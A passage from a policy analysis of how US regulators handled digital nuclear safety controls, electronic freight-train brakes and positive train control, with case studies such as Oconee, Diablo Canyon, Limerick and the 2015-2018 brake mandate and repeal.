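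Analog equipment can share faults too, for instance if a factory makes a bad batch of parts. But those parts tend to fail at different times, as Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, and this has helped plants cope. Identical programs can fail simultaneously. Programs are also harder to test. An analog circuit behaves smoothly, so engineers who test a sample of conditions can be fairly confident about the conditions in between, whereas a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next.

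In November 1994 an emergency cooling pump at the Turkey Point plant in Florida failed to start during a test because of a fault in a sequencer, a digital device that starts emergency equipment in the right order. The plant had four sequencers, which continually tested themselves. Self-testing is one of the main attractions of digital equipment, but a programming error in this function could block a real emergency signal during five of the sixteen steps in the testing cycle. All four sequencers had the error. In its report to the NRC, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), the owner put the chance that a sequencer would ignore a signal from its own part of the plant at one in four. The error did not matter in accidents where the plant also lost outside power. It had gone unnoticed since late 1991 because the people who checked the software had not tried a real signal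 during every step of the test.

The National Research Council found that having separate teams write separate programs for the same task is a less effective remedy than one would expect. In one experiment, 27 programmers wrote programs to the same requirements, which included calculating an angle from three points. Eight of them had trouble when the three points lay in a straight line, although their methods and mistakes were different. Some problems are harder than others, and people tend to go wrong in the same places. The council's committee therefore told the regulator to keep its assumption that software could fail in every channel at once. The committee was stricter than the regulator about equipment from two different suppliers, which it said the agency was too ready to accept as proof of independence.

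The NRC had set its policy in July 1993, in its staff requirements memorandum on SECY-93-087. A plant's owner had to assume that a shared fault had struck the digital system and show that the plant could cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If the fault would disable a safety function, the owner had to provide a different way of performing it, which could be ordinary equipment of good enough quality. The commissioners had softened their staff's draft. They let owners use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, because such a failure was so unlikely, and they did not require hard-wired backups in every case.

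Industry thought the policy was still too severe. Nuclear Energy Insider's *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* reports that John Connelly, an engineering manager at the plant operator Exelon, complained that the guidance effectively assigned software failure a probability of 1. Benner and Arndt (2021), writing from inside the agency in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, say the NRC treated the failure as possible but unlikely. Both descriptions are fair, because the commissioners thought the failure unlikely, but owners had to plan as though it would happen unless the design had enough built-in variety or was simple enough to test completely.

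Some requirement of this kind was reasonable, because nobody could measure the chance of a shared fault and the consequences of a failed shutdown could be severe. Britain and Finland were also cautious, requiring hard-wired backups at Sizewell B and Olkiluoto 3. But by 2010 fully digital protection systems were running in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain, so caution did not have to prevent adoption. The weaker part of the American policy was its breadth. NRC staff conceded in their 2016 draft that the agency had no graded approach, and that this put a heavy burden on owners, especially when equipment merely contained a small digital component.

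### Rewriting the guidance

In 1997 the Research Council found that the NRC had largely improvised its digital reviews case by case, because it and the industry had not agreed on criteria. That year the agency added digital systems to the manual its reviewers use. Because testing finished software could not show whether it was safe, reviewers would also examine how the supplier had specified, written and checked it. This made sense technically, but it meant that the NRC reviewed designs while engineers were still working on them, and both sides had to keep up with changing documents.

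In November 2006 industry representatives told the commissioners that they doubted they could get digital safety systems licensed. The NRC ran a project from January 2007 to 2011, with working groups on common-cause failure, cybersecurity, the licensing process and other topics. A guide from the project sorted applications into three tiers, with the lightest review for equipment the NRC had already approved and the heaviest for new equipment. The guide also let owners submit documents in stages as the design progressed.

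The guide was only a partial success. *Licensing Modifications to Digital Safety Systems* (2017), an NRC paper on lessons from the guide's first use, lists the tiers among the ideas that had not worked. The effort a review took also depended on how complex the system was, whether the plant already had suitable backups, and how much of the supplier's equipment the earlier approval covered. Benner and Arndt add that the project had concentrated on problems expected at new reactors, leaving owners of old ones with less help.

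Plant owners kept telling the commissioners they would hold back on digital controls until reviews became more predictable. In February 2016 the commissioners rejected their staff's proposed rule, which would have adopted a newer engineering standard with extra conditions for digital equipment. They asked instead for a broader strategy and wanted any new requirements to be performance standards. They also said the agency's rules should not be "an unnecessary impediment" to digital technology in nuclear plants, according to the NRC's *Integrated Action Plan to Modernize Digital Instrumentation and Controls Regulatory Infrastructure* (2017).

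The most useful result was new guidance in May 2018, which explained how owners could put digital equipment into less critical safety systems, such as the chillers that cool safety equipment, without asking the NRC first. An owner had to show from the design, the quality of the work and the equipment's record that failure was sufficiently unlikely. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, says the guidance took more than three years and over 50 public meetings. The institute then ran 11 workshops that included NRC inspectors, which was sensible because inspectors later decide whether an owner applied the guidance correctly.

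In December 2018 the agency also offered a different route for large upgrades. The owner waits until the design is more mature, applies once instead of twice, and gets a decision earlier in the project. Inspectors then check the remaining work.

The 1993 policy itself remained in place until May 2023, when the commissioners approved a revision, set out in the NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), that lets owners use estimates of risk. An owner may now show that a shared fault would not matter much to safety, or that good design makes it unlikely enough. A separate backup is required only if the fault would be significant and the other measures fall short.

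These changes answered real complaints, and the agency deserves credit for admitting that its earlier attempts fell short. But thirty years passed between the first policy and its revision. Repeated reform can also slow adoption, because an owner who expects easier rules in a few years has a reason to keep repairing old equipment until then.

### Four applications

Owners have filed few applications to replace a whole protection system. Four of them show how the process worked before and after the reforms.

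| Plant | Filed | Result | Time | Main known cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee, South Carolina | February 2005, withdrawn; again January 2008 | Approved January 2010, installed 2011 to 2013 | 24 months for the second application | Owner and supplier had not followed existing guidance |
| Diablo Canyon, California | October 2011 | Approved December 2016, apparently never installed | 62 months | Unclear; first trial of a new review process |
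| Turkey Point, Florida | July 2022 | Suspended June 2023 at the owner's request | 11 months before suspension | Owner's supply problems |
| Limerick, Pennsylvania | September 2022 | Approved January 2026, installation to follow | 39 months | Owner's late design information, at least in part |

Duke Energy, which owns Oconee, first applied in February 2005 but later withdrew the application, as recorded in the NRC's notice, *Duke Power Company LLC, Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2006). The supplier, Areva, was still designing the software, and the NRC wanted to see final documents. The second application required 142 submissions and four NRC audits, some in Germany, where Areva tested the equipment.

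Nuclear Engineering International attributed the slow pace of the review mainly to Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-standing guidance on checking software without giving the NRC enough information to judge the alternatives. Areva wanted to rely on a simulation tool that the agency had never reviewed, and the NRC accepted factory tests instead to avoid further delay. The agency also contributed to the slow pace by issuing new guidance during the review. Because it had approved Areva's basic equipment in 2000, Duke had to explain everything that had changed since. Duke was also adopting a new approach to fire safety at the same time, which the American Nuclear Society reports was a bigger challenge than the company had expected.

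Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) applied in October 2011 to replace the protection equipment at Diablo Canyon, called Eagle 21, which was already digital. The new design divided the work between two different technologies, partly to reduce the risk of a shared fault. The NRC waived its fees and used the project to try out its 2011 guide, which allowed about 18 months from application to decision. The review took more than five years and 21 supplementary letters, which the NRC's approval, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016), lists by date. The letters do not show which side was waiting for the other.

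In August 2016, four months before the NRC approved the new system, PG&E asked California's utility regulator for permission to retire the plant (*Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company for Approval of the Retirement*, 2016). The regulator agreed to closure by 2025 (CPUC, 2018). PG&E seems never to have installed the new system. In March 2023 the plant's independent safety committee was still reviewing Eagle 21, according to *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* by Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter. This is strong evidence but not proof, since an agenda item does not describe what is in every cabinet. In April 2026 the NRC extended the plant's licences by 20 years, subject to the state's approval, as Hayes reports in *Current Status*. If the NRC had approved the system on the original timetable, PG&E would have had about twelve years to use it before the planned closure, and might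 well have installed it.

Turkey Point's owner applied in July 2022, twenty-eight years after the sequencer fault. In June 2023 it asked the NRC to suspend the review because it could not get the materials it needed, and it planned to return with a smaller project. The NRC's *Annual Update* (2023) on its digital work records both requests.

Limerick's owner, Constellation, applied two months after Turkey Point's owner did. Its plan merges three systems into one, which no American plant had tried. In May 2023 the company told the NRC that its final design was running late, and the agency moved its target for a decision from March to October 2024 because it was still waiting for information. Approval came about fourteen months after the new target, and the company's lateness in 2023 may not explain all of that delay. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million and plans to install the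 equipment in phases during refuelling shutdowns.

Both the company and the NRC describe Limerick as a first of its kind. The claim depends on Limerick's merging of several systems, because sixteen years earlier the NRC (2010) had called Oconee the first plant with an approved digital system combining reactor protection and emergency functions.

### Whose delay was it?

Much of the delay in these four cases arose on the owners' side. The NRC played no part in the supply problem at Turkey Point, and it could not finish reviewing a Limerick design that did not yet exist. The Nuclear Energy Institute said the Oconee review took five years, which is right only if one includes the withdrawn application and the months before Duke filed again.

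But the NRC's review times, like the FDA's, leave out owners who never applied, and the agency's larger effect was probably on them. In 2016 its staff wrote that some owners were hesitant to apply unless it reduced regulatory uncertainty. In a survey by Nuclear Energy Insider, 39 per cent of nuclear firms named the lack of regulatory progress as their biggest obstacle to digital technology, though most named something else.

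The timing of the decision particularly deterred owners. Under the older process, an owner received approval only after the supplier had built the system and tested it at the factory, when the owner had already spent much of the money. In the adoption formula, this raised L, the loss if the regulator refuses, even if refusal was unlikely. Connelly called it a financial risk that most owners "simply cannot tolerate", and noted that companies building new reactors got decisions earlier.

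NRC staff objected to approving designs before factory tests because the tests often lead to significant design changes, and an earlier safety finding might no longer hold. They also could not issue a finding that depended on conditions the owner had yet to meet. In 2017 they considered giving a provisional opinion by letter before the tests, but didn't know whether it would reassure anyone enough to invest. The 2018 process goes further by giving a real approval earlier and leaving inspectors to confirm the rest. If the design changes a lot after approval, the NRC must review it again. The owner still bears some risk, but much less of it after spending the money.

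NRC approval of a supplier's equipment did not by itself allow a plant to use it, much as the FDA reviews a drug technology only as part of a particular product. The NRC had approved several digital platforms for general use by 2000, but it took Duke ten more years to get one approved for Oconee.

### The systems that needed no approval

Some of a nuclear plant's control equipment, such as the systems that regulate the turbine or the ordinary flow of water to the steam generators, usually doesn't count as safety equipment. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets an owner change a plant without prior approval if the change stays within certain limits. For example, the change must not create a malfunction whose result differs from those in the plant's safety analysis. Changes to non-safety systems often stayed within these limits, but a digital protection system usually didn't, because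 it introduced the possibility of a shared software fault.

Exelon began upgrading the water-supply controls at several plants, including Limerick, in the 1990s. By 2018, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, owners across the country had largely finished converting their non-safety systems to digital. So the same companies, and in Limerick's case the same plant, adopted digital technology faster where they could decide for themselves than where they needed permission.

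This is the best evidence in the case that gating held back uptake, because it compares the same owners and broadly the same technology over the same decades. But non-safety systems are also easier to design, their faults matter less, and they earn their owners more. At Oconee, failures in the old reactor control system had often caused two shutdowns a year. Power Magazine reports none from that cause after the switch to a digital version, which was complete by the end of 1998, and each avoided shutdown meant more electricity to sell. A new protection system mostly guards against rare accidents, so the owner gains less from it in an ordinary year. Some of the difference in uptake would therefore have appeared even if the NRC had treated both kinds of system alike.

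The lighter procedure also had problems. The NRC found that several owners had improperly carried out or documented their own safety assessments when they installed digital equipment under section 50.59. In 2013 it wrote to the Nuclear Energy Institute about weaknesses in the industry's guidance, some of which was out of date. Owners then became more nervous about using the procedure, until the 2018 guidance clarified what the NRC would accept. Owners evidently need clear instructions for approving their own changes as much as they do for formal review.

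### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The NRC exists because Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had done both since the 1950s. Critics said it played down safety problems to help the industry grow, and hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s showed that some of its own experts doubted the systems it was approving. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to the new NRC and research and development to a separate agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy.

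At the Limerick plant, the Department of Energy supported the digital project through a programme that helps existing reactors run longer, while the NRC judged whether the design was safe.

Two recent measures push the NRC towards enabling the use of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the agency to update its mission statement to say that its licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, ordered a broad revision of the agency's regulations and fixed deadlines for its decisions, including 18 months for a new reactor. The deadlines can be paused only if the applicant is at fault. The order also told the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. The agency now lists among its functions "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the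 benefit of society".

The case for this change resembles Huber's complaint about gatekeepers. Nuclear reviewers, like the FDA's, have little to gain from leniency, and a duty to avoid unnecessary limits may correct that. With the ageing controls, for example, delay left plants with parts that were failing more often. Supporters can also argue that a delayed reactor may mean more electricity from coal or gas, which harms health in ways that nuclear safety reviewers do not count. The ADVANCE Act's wording does not require the agency to approve anything unsafe.

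Opponents answer that a regulator's mission matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with software. The Research Council found no generally reliable way to tell whether two programs would fail independently. Reviewers therefore have to use judgement, and if the government expects their agency to enable deployment on a deadline, they may learn to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Applicants also lose if the public stops trusting the agency's approvals, and Congress had already seen something like this happen once.

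The objection applies more strongly to promoting nuclear power than to encouraging better controls. A digital protection system can make an existing reactor safer, so a safety agency has good reason to want owners to consider it. Whether the country should build more reactors is a question of energy policy, and an agency that has argued for building more will find it harder to reject a particular reactor.

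The NRC does not seem to have needed a promotional mission to improve its rules. It issued the 2018 guidance and revised the common-cause policy before the ADVANCE Act became law, because it thought unclear requirements were keeping useful equipment out of plants. The reforms were slow, though, and the commissioners had to press their staff in 2016 after industry complained, so outside pressure for speed can be useful. A firm deadline might have helped at Diablo Canyon, where the review outlasted the owner's plans for the plant, but it would have done little for Turkey Point, whose owner asked for the review to stop.

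## Freight trains: electronically controlled brakes

American freight trains still stop with air brakes that work on the principle George Westinghouse introduced in the 1870s. In 2008 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the railway safety regulator in the US Department of Transportation, tried to persuade railroads to switch to brakes that respond to an electronic signal. Unlike drug companies and nuclear plant owners, who worried about winning approval for new technology, the railroads had permission in advance, along with published technical requirements and a promise of fewer inspections. They equipped about a dozen trains with the electronic brakes but later stopped using them.

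### How the signal travels

An air pipe runs the length of a freight train, and each car carries its own tank of compressed air. To brake, the driver lets some air out of the pipe at the locomotive. When the drop in pressure reaches a car, a valve sends air from that car's tank to press the brake shoes against the wheels. The drop travels from the first car to the last, so the cars brake one after another.

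The brake pipe can be a mile and a half long. Even at the speed of sound, which it never quite reaches, the braking signal would take about seven seconds to get to the last car. At 50 miles an hour, the train covers some 500 feet in that time. The front cars slow before the rear cars do, so the back of the train pushes into the front, sometimes hard enough to cause a derailment.

The pipe also refills the tanks, but not while the brakes are on. A driver who wants to brake a little less has to release the brakes completely, and on a steep slope may need them again before the tanks are full.

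Electronically controlled pneumatic brakes send the braking command down a cable to a small computer on each car, so all the cars brake at once. Air still presses the shoes against the wheels, but the air pipe no longer carries the command, so it can refill the tanks continuously. The driver can ease the brakes gradually, and the system reports any car whose brakes fail to respond. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2008 rule, *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Brake Systems*, gives the reduction in stopping distance as 40 to 60 per cent for the longest trains. Canadian Pacific reported reductions of up to 60 per cent on its coal trains, according to the trade magazine Progressive Railroading.

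But railroads had also improved the old system. In an arrangement called distributed power, they often place extra locomotives in the middle or at the back of a train and control them by radio, so that the air signal starts from several points. A radio device on the last car can trigger emergency braking from the rear within a second. The new brakes were therefore a smaller improvement than a comparison with Westinghouse's system suggests.

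### The 2008 rule

The FRA helped write industry standards for the new brakes in 1997, and later paid for a safety analysis and a cost-benefit study. In 2007 it allowed BNSF and Norfolk Southern, two of the largest railroads, to run trial trains with fewer inspections. A rule issued in October 2008 extended similar terms to all railroads.

The rule set performance requirements for railroads that chose to fit the brakes, but did not require any to do so. Most of these requirements came from the industry's own standards, which ensure that equipment from different makers works together. In return, the rule relaxed some existing requirements. A train with conventional brakes must stop for an inspection every 1,000 miles, or every 1,500 for certain long-haul trains. A train with the new brakes could go up to 3,500 miles, far enough to take containers from Los Angeles to Chicago without a routine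 brake test. Such a train could also depart with 5 per cent of its brakes not working.

The FRA justified the relief by noting that the new brakes check themselves continuously. It also found that strictly enforcing the existing law on moving defective cars would discourage railroads from adopting the brakes. The train drivers' union opposed that exemption.

GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2008) reports that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) forecast costs of $1.7 billion and benefits of $9.7 billion. The benefits included fuel savings, less wheel wear, faster journeys and fewer accidents. But the forecast assumed a certain level of adoption and did not show that railroads would choose the brakes. In the agency's *FRA Issues Final Rule on Advanced Train Braking Technology* (2008), its administrator said he believed that railroads and car owners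 would make the necessary investments.

### About a dozen trains

Norfolk Southern ran the first train under the new terms in October 2007, with 115 coal wagons, and planned to equip 440 wagons and 30 locomotives within months, Railway Gazette reported. According to a timeline in GAO's *Train Braking* (2016), BNSF then ran two coal trains from Wyoming to Alabama, Canadian Pacific ran two in British Columbia, and Union Pacific tried the brakes on routes from California to Texas and Seattle. In 2015 BNSF and Norfolk Southern began running a train together between Wyoming and Georgia. The timeline lists about a dozen trains from 2007 on, nearly all carrying coal.

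At 115 cars each, a dozen trains would have about 1,400 cars. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million freight cars in service, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brake System Safety Standards for Freight and Other Non-Passenger Trains and Equipment* (2024). The forecast was much higher. If only half of the $1.7 billion went on cars, it would pay for more than 100,000 at the roughly $7,600 per car that the department later estimated for tank cars. Actual uptake was therefore roughly a hundredth of what the FRA expected.

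By June 2016, four of the five large railroads that had used the brakes had stopped using them. All five told GAO that poor reliability would prevent any gain in efficiency. Some had trouble with the cable and the connectors between cars, and signals from one train sometimes made another stop without warning. One railroad said that failures delayed trains with the new brakes by about seven hours on average, compared with less than two for conventional trains. Three of the five could not attribute any fuel savings to the brakes. Norfolk Southern ended two of its services because the power station that received the coal had closed.

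These complaints are hard to check because only two of the five gave GAO extensive data. The FRA required regular reports on reliability and wheel wear as a condition of its early waivers, but its officials said they received none. The 2008 rule later replaced two of those waivers. The agency missed a chance to learn from the trials in exchange for the relief it granted.

The relief was also small compared with the cost of the brakes. A research company owned by the railroads' trade association estimated in 2014 that longer distances between inspections would save $220 to $300 per car per year. At that rate, brakes costing $7,600 per car would take 25 to 35 years to pay off.

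### Mixed fleets and split costs

North American railroads pull one another's cars, and any locomotive can haul any car. A car with only electronic brakes cannot respond to an air signal, so its brakes don't work in an ordinary train. A car with both systems can run in either kind of train, but its owner has to buy and maintain two sets of equipment, and the electronic set does nothing until the car joins a train that uses it.

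Economists call this a network effect, because the value of one firm's equipment depends on how many others have it. Suppose that a yard makes up trains of 100 cars at random from a large pool, and that a train can use the new brakes if no more than five of its cars lack them. If half the pool has the new brakes, almost no trains qualify. If 90 per cent has them, only about six trains in a hundred qualify, so nearly all the investment has to come before most of the benefit.

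Coal trains avoid this problem because the same cars often shuttle between one mine and one power station. A railroad can equip a single train and see the gains at once, which probably explains why most of the trials involved coal.

The company that pays for the brakes may also not be the one that benefits. Oil companies and leasing firms own most tank cars, while railroads own the locomotives and buy the fuel. In 2015 the department estimated the 20-year costs and savings of fitting the brakes to 633 oil and ethanol trains. The table shows these totals per train, on the assumption that car owners pay to equip the cars and gain from reduced wheel wear, while railroads pay the remaining costs and keep the other savings.

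| Per train, over 20 years | Cost | Savings | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad | $189,000 | $365,000 | +$176,000 |
| Car owners | $590,000 | $37,000 | −$553,000 |
| Together | $779,000 | $402,000 | −$377,000 |

The railroad would gain money, but the car owners would lose three times as much. If the combined figure were positive, the railroad could offer the owners cheaper haulage in return for equipping their cars. On these figures, the owners would still lose money even if the railroad gave them its entire gain. Split incentives make the investment look worse to the owners, but it would lose money overall even without them. The remaining case for the brakes was safety, which benefits people who live near the track as well as the companies.

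### The 2015 mandate

By 2015 the department had decided that encouragement was not enough for trains carrying oil. Rail shipments of crude grew from 1.4 million barrels in April 2010 to 12.8 million in April 2016, despite falling by more than half in the last year of that period. In July 2013 an oil train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people.

The May 2015 rule applied to trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid. To travel faster than 30 miles an hour, those carrying crude oil needed the new brakes by 2021 and those carrying ethanol by 2023. The Association of American Railroads, a trade group, appealed to the department and lost, and industry groups sued.

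Much of the argument was over how many vehicles would need the equipment.

| | Department | Association of American Railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives | 2,500, for $80 million | 20,000, for $1,766 million |
| Tank cars | 60,000, for $373 million | 133,000, for $1,037 million |
| Staff to train | 51,500, for $40 million | 78,000, for $239 million |
| Total over 20 years | $493 million | $3,042 million |

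The department assumed that railroads would keep a separate fleet for oil and ethanol. The association replied that railroads send locomotives wherever they need them and could not set some aside. Six of the eight outside experts who commented to GAO thought a separate fleet was possible, though four of the six expected it to require some management. Their view favours the department's estimate over the railroads', at least on locomotives, where the two differed most. The department's estimate had also gone through public comment, while the railroads' had not.

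The two sides also disagreed about safety. The department ran 414 computer simulations of derailments and concluded that 19.7 per cent fewer tank cars would puncture with the new brakes than with distributed power. The association ran 420 simulations and found that on a 100-car train only 1.2 fewer cars would reach the point of derailment.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the association counted cars that reached the accident and the department counted cars that broke open. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a car going 10 per cent slower hits with 19 per cent less energy. Faster braking could therefore prevent many punctures even if it kept few cars from derailing. The association answered that brakes affect how fast a train stops but not what happens to cars once they leave the track. Six of the ten experts who commented thought the brakes were unlikely to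 have much effect at that stage, although three of the six would not rule it out.

The association and the department also disagreed on how much time the brakes saved. The association put it at about two seconds on a 100-car train, while the department cited a manufacturer's figure of 8.5 seconds for full braking on the last car of a 110-car train.

### The reviews and the repeal

In December 2015 Congress told the department to arrange physical tests, have GAO review the costs and benefits, and then repeal the brake requirement if the new analysis did not justify it. In October 2016 GAO took no side, but found that the department had based its estimates of business benefits on limited data and presented them as single figures rather than ranges. It also found that the department had published too little about its safety model for outsiders to repeat the work, and one researcher who tried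 had failed.

The estimate of fuel savings shows the problem. The department first assumed 5 per cent, then cut the figure to 2.5 per cent because Canadian Pacific had achieved its 5.4 per cent on favourable terrain. Fuel made up almost half of the business benefits, and nobody had good evidence for either number. The department rejected GAO's criticisms, arguing that its simulations applied the laws of physics to chosen scenarios, so statistical margins of error did not apply. That answers a complaint about sampling, but it does not justify keeping the model's inputs from outsiders.

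The National Academies reported in October 2017 that they could not say conclusively how well the new brakes performed in an emergency compared with other systems, according to *Department of Transportation Repeals Controversial Rail Brake Rule*, an account by the law firm Holland & Knight. The railroads' association quotes them as calling the department's approach "incomplete and unconvincing". This finding about the evidence left open the possibility that the brakes were better.

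That month the department published a revised analysis, in which it estimated the cost at $375.5 million to $491.7 million, nearly three times the benefit. The top of that range almost matches the 2015 estimate, so the main change was in the total benefits, which had fallen to well under $200 million. The department had earlier expected $254 million from business savings alone. In December 2017 the department, now under new leadership, announced that it would drop the requirement, and completed the repeal in September 2018.

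Supporters of the brakes could fairly object that the outcome depended on who had to produce the evidence. The railroads had run the trials and held most of the operating data, and the department lost partly because it had so little data. Still, a regulator that imposes half a billion dollars in costs should be able to show what the public gets in return, and the department could not do so.

### Slow to adopt, or right to doubt?

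The railroads had good reasons not to convert their general fleet. They tested the brakes for two decades and had cheaper ways to get some of the same benefits. They were also preparing to install automatic train control, which Congress ordered in 2008. In 2015 the department estimated that the companies would lose money on the brakes even on oil and ethanol trains, where it thought the case was strong enough for a mandate.

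The American railroads' position on coal trains is weaker. South Africa's Transnet began with one coal train in 2000 and had converted its whole coal fleet by 2009, and some Australian railways have used electronically controlled brakes on coal and iron ore trains since 2005. Representatives of two Australian railways and a South African expert told GAO that the new brakes were more reliable than the old ones. American railroads say those trains run on dedicated track and their cars stay together. The department responded that the cars on many American trains also stay together, though those trains don't run on dedicated track.

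Some of the difference may come from the equipment. Some railways abroad use electronic brakes alone, whereas American railroads were likely to fit both electronic and conventional brakes so that their cars could still run in trains with other cars. An Australian railway representative and the South African expert said that the combined version tends to be less reliable because it has more parts that can fail. If so, sharing cars both delayed the benefits of the new brakes and pushed American railroads towards a less reliable version. Eight of GAO's 13 experts expected reliability to improve with wider use, but no single railroad had much reason to pay for experience that would benefit the others.

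The companies were therefore probably right to doubt the forecast, but they have not shown that the brakes would fail on a well-chosen group of trains. Publishing their trial data would have helped settle the question.

### After East Palestine

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying vinyl chloride and other chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and people began asking about the repealed rule. The rule would not have covered that train, because it applied to long lines of tank cars filled with flammable liquid and this was a mixed freight train.

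The Association of American Railroads again cited high failure rates in its fact sheet *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic (ECP) Brakes* (2023), updated that March, and argued that distributed power was the practical alternative. The FRA shifted slightly, setting up a working group the same month to consider better train braking, including distributed power, electronic brakes or both. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had already recommended the new brakes for certain freight trains.

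The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) found that no American freight railroad was using electronically controlled brakes and that there was no consensus on what to do next. It also gave the increasing length of trains as a reason to reconsider them. In FRA tests with locomotives only at the front, refilling the air brakes took three times as long on a 200-car train as on a 100-car train. Both manufacturers told the Academies they were still working to make the electronic system cheaper and more reliable. The voluntary rules from 2008 remained in force in 2024, so a railroad that decided to adopt the brakes could still claim the relief.

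## Train control: from voluntary adoption to a legal deadline

While the FRA was inviting railroads to change their brakes, it was also encouraging them to install positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Railroads had put little of it into service by 2008, when Congress ordered them to install it on their main passenger lines and many freight lines by the end of 2015, but they didn't finish until December 2020.

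### How the system stops a train

A computer in the locomotive needs the train's position and the distance it may travel. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) describes one design that finds the position by satellite and two that use equipment fixed to the track. The railroad sends the train its movement authority (the stretch of track it may use) and any temporary speed limits, for example where a crew is repairing the rails. The computer already stores a map of the line with its permanent speed limits, slopes and curves.

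The computer keeps recalculating how much room the train needs to stop. Suppose a freight train needs a mile to stop from 50 miles an hour. If it slows at a steady rate, it must be down to 35 miles an hour with half a mile left, and 25 with a quarter of a mile left. The computer warns the driver before the train exceeds this limit. If the driver does not respond, the system applies the ordinary brakes, and then the emergency brakes if those are not enough. The crew cannot release the brakes until the train has stopped completely, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026).

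Stopping distance varies with a train's load and the state of the rails, so designers have to leave a margin. A heavy train may run past its limit if the margin is too small, but a margin that is too large makes the system brake trains that were in no danger. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that unnecessary stops can significantly disrupt a railroad's operations.

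The law requires positive train control to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. The system does not prevent trains from hitting vehicles at road crossings or people on the track, which is how the vast majority of rail deaths happen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018).

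### Decades of encouragement

In the 1920s federal regulators began ordering some railroads to fit devices that warned drivers or stopped trains. The equipment was expensive, and after the Second World War, as passenger traffic fell, the regulators let railroads remove much of it.

In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to study whether it could require automatic train control. In 1987, after a collision between a commuter train and a freight train hurt 153 people, the board recommended requiring automatic train control. It put the idea on its first list of most-wanted safety improvements in 1990 and kept it there until Congress acted. The FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010) recounts this history.

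In 1994 the FRA told Congress that the technology could bring substantial benefits, but that the safety gains alone did not justify a mandate. It chose to encourage the technology instead, and committed about $40 million to prototypes in the Pacific Northwest, Michigan, Illinois, Alaska and parts of the East. The Illinois project was meant to give the industry a single open design. It did not prove workable as planned, but it sped up later projects.

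The FRA's own signal rules were also an obstacle. The agency had last amended them in 1984, when most signals ran on electrical relays, and railroads that wanted to test computer-based systems needed waivers. In 1997 it asked a committee of railroads, unions and suppliers to help write better rules. The result was the Federal Railroad Administration's *Standards for Development and Use of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control Systems* (2005), a performance standard that let a railroad use any computer-based design if it showed that the new system was at least as safe as the one it replaced. The standard did not require railroads to install anything. In a press release, the Federal Railroad Administration (2005) predicted that it would "accelerate the deployment" of the technology.

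The standard made development easier. In December 2006 the FRA approved a system for 35 of BNSF's subdivisions, which are sections of its network. CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific worked on similar designs, and smaller railroads such as the Alaska Railroad began their own. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, already had two systems in service. It had installed the one on its Michigan line voluntarily, but for the one on its fast route between New Haven and Boston, the FRA ordered all railroads using the route to equip their locomotives. Adoption in this period was therefore not entirely voluntary.

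But the mileage stayed low. In the years after the standard took effect, nine railroads had eleven projects covering a little over 4,000 miles of track, about 7 per cent of the 57,536 route miles the law eventually covered. Some of these projects were still in development, so the share in daily service by 2008 was probably lower.

### Why the railroads held back

The main reason was cost. In 1999 the FRA's advisory committee estimated that a basic system on the largest railroads would cost $1.2 billion over 20 years and prevent accidents costing about $500 million. A more advanced version, which would also help manage traffic, would cost $7.8 billion and prevent accidents costing about $850 million. The extra $6.6 billion would prevent only $350 million more in accident costs. Railroads could justify the advanced version only if it also saved them money, and the committee could not agree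 whether it would.

The 2005 standard reduced D and q, the expected delay and the chance of refusal in the adoption formula. But better guidance could not fix the obstacle, which was that the cost, C, was larger than the benefit, B. Even if the railroads had received the whole $500 million in safety benefits, they would have lost $700 million on the basic system without any delay in approval.

Railroads also run trains on one another's lines, so a locomotive has to work with the system on every line it uses. The mixed-fleet problem is still milder than with electronic brakes, because only locomotives and track need the equipment. The FRA's pilot projects were supposed to produce common standards, but these "proved elusive".

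Some members of the public stood to gain more than the railroads did, and an FRA report in 2004 found that the wider benefits could be substantial. The size of those benefits was controversial, but nobody submitted data to challenge the finding that the safety benefits were small compared with the cost. The FRA later acknowledged that, before the accidents that prompted the law, it, the railroads and the NTSB had generally accepted slow adoption because the system was so expensive. The FRA had invited railroads to buy the system even though, by its own figures, the safety benefits did not justify the cost, and most railroads bought only a little of it.

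### Chatsworth and the 2008 law

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a stop signal and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died and more than a hundred were injured. Positive train control is designed to prevent this kind of crash. President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, less than five weeks later.

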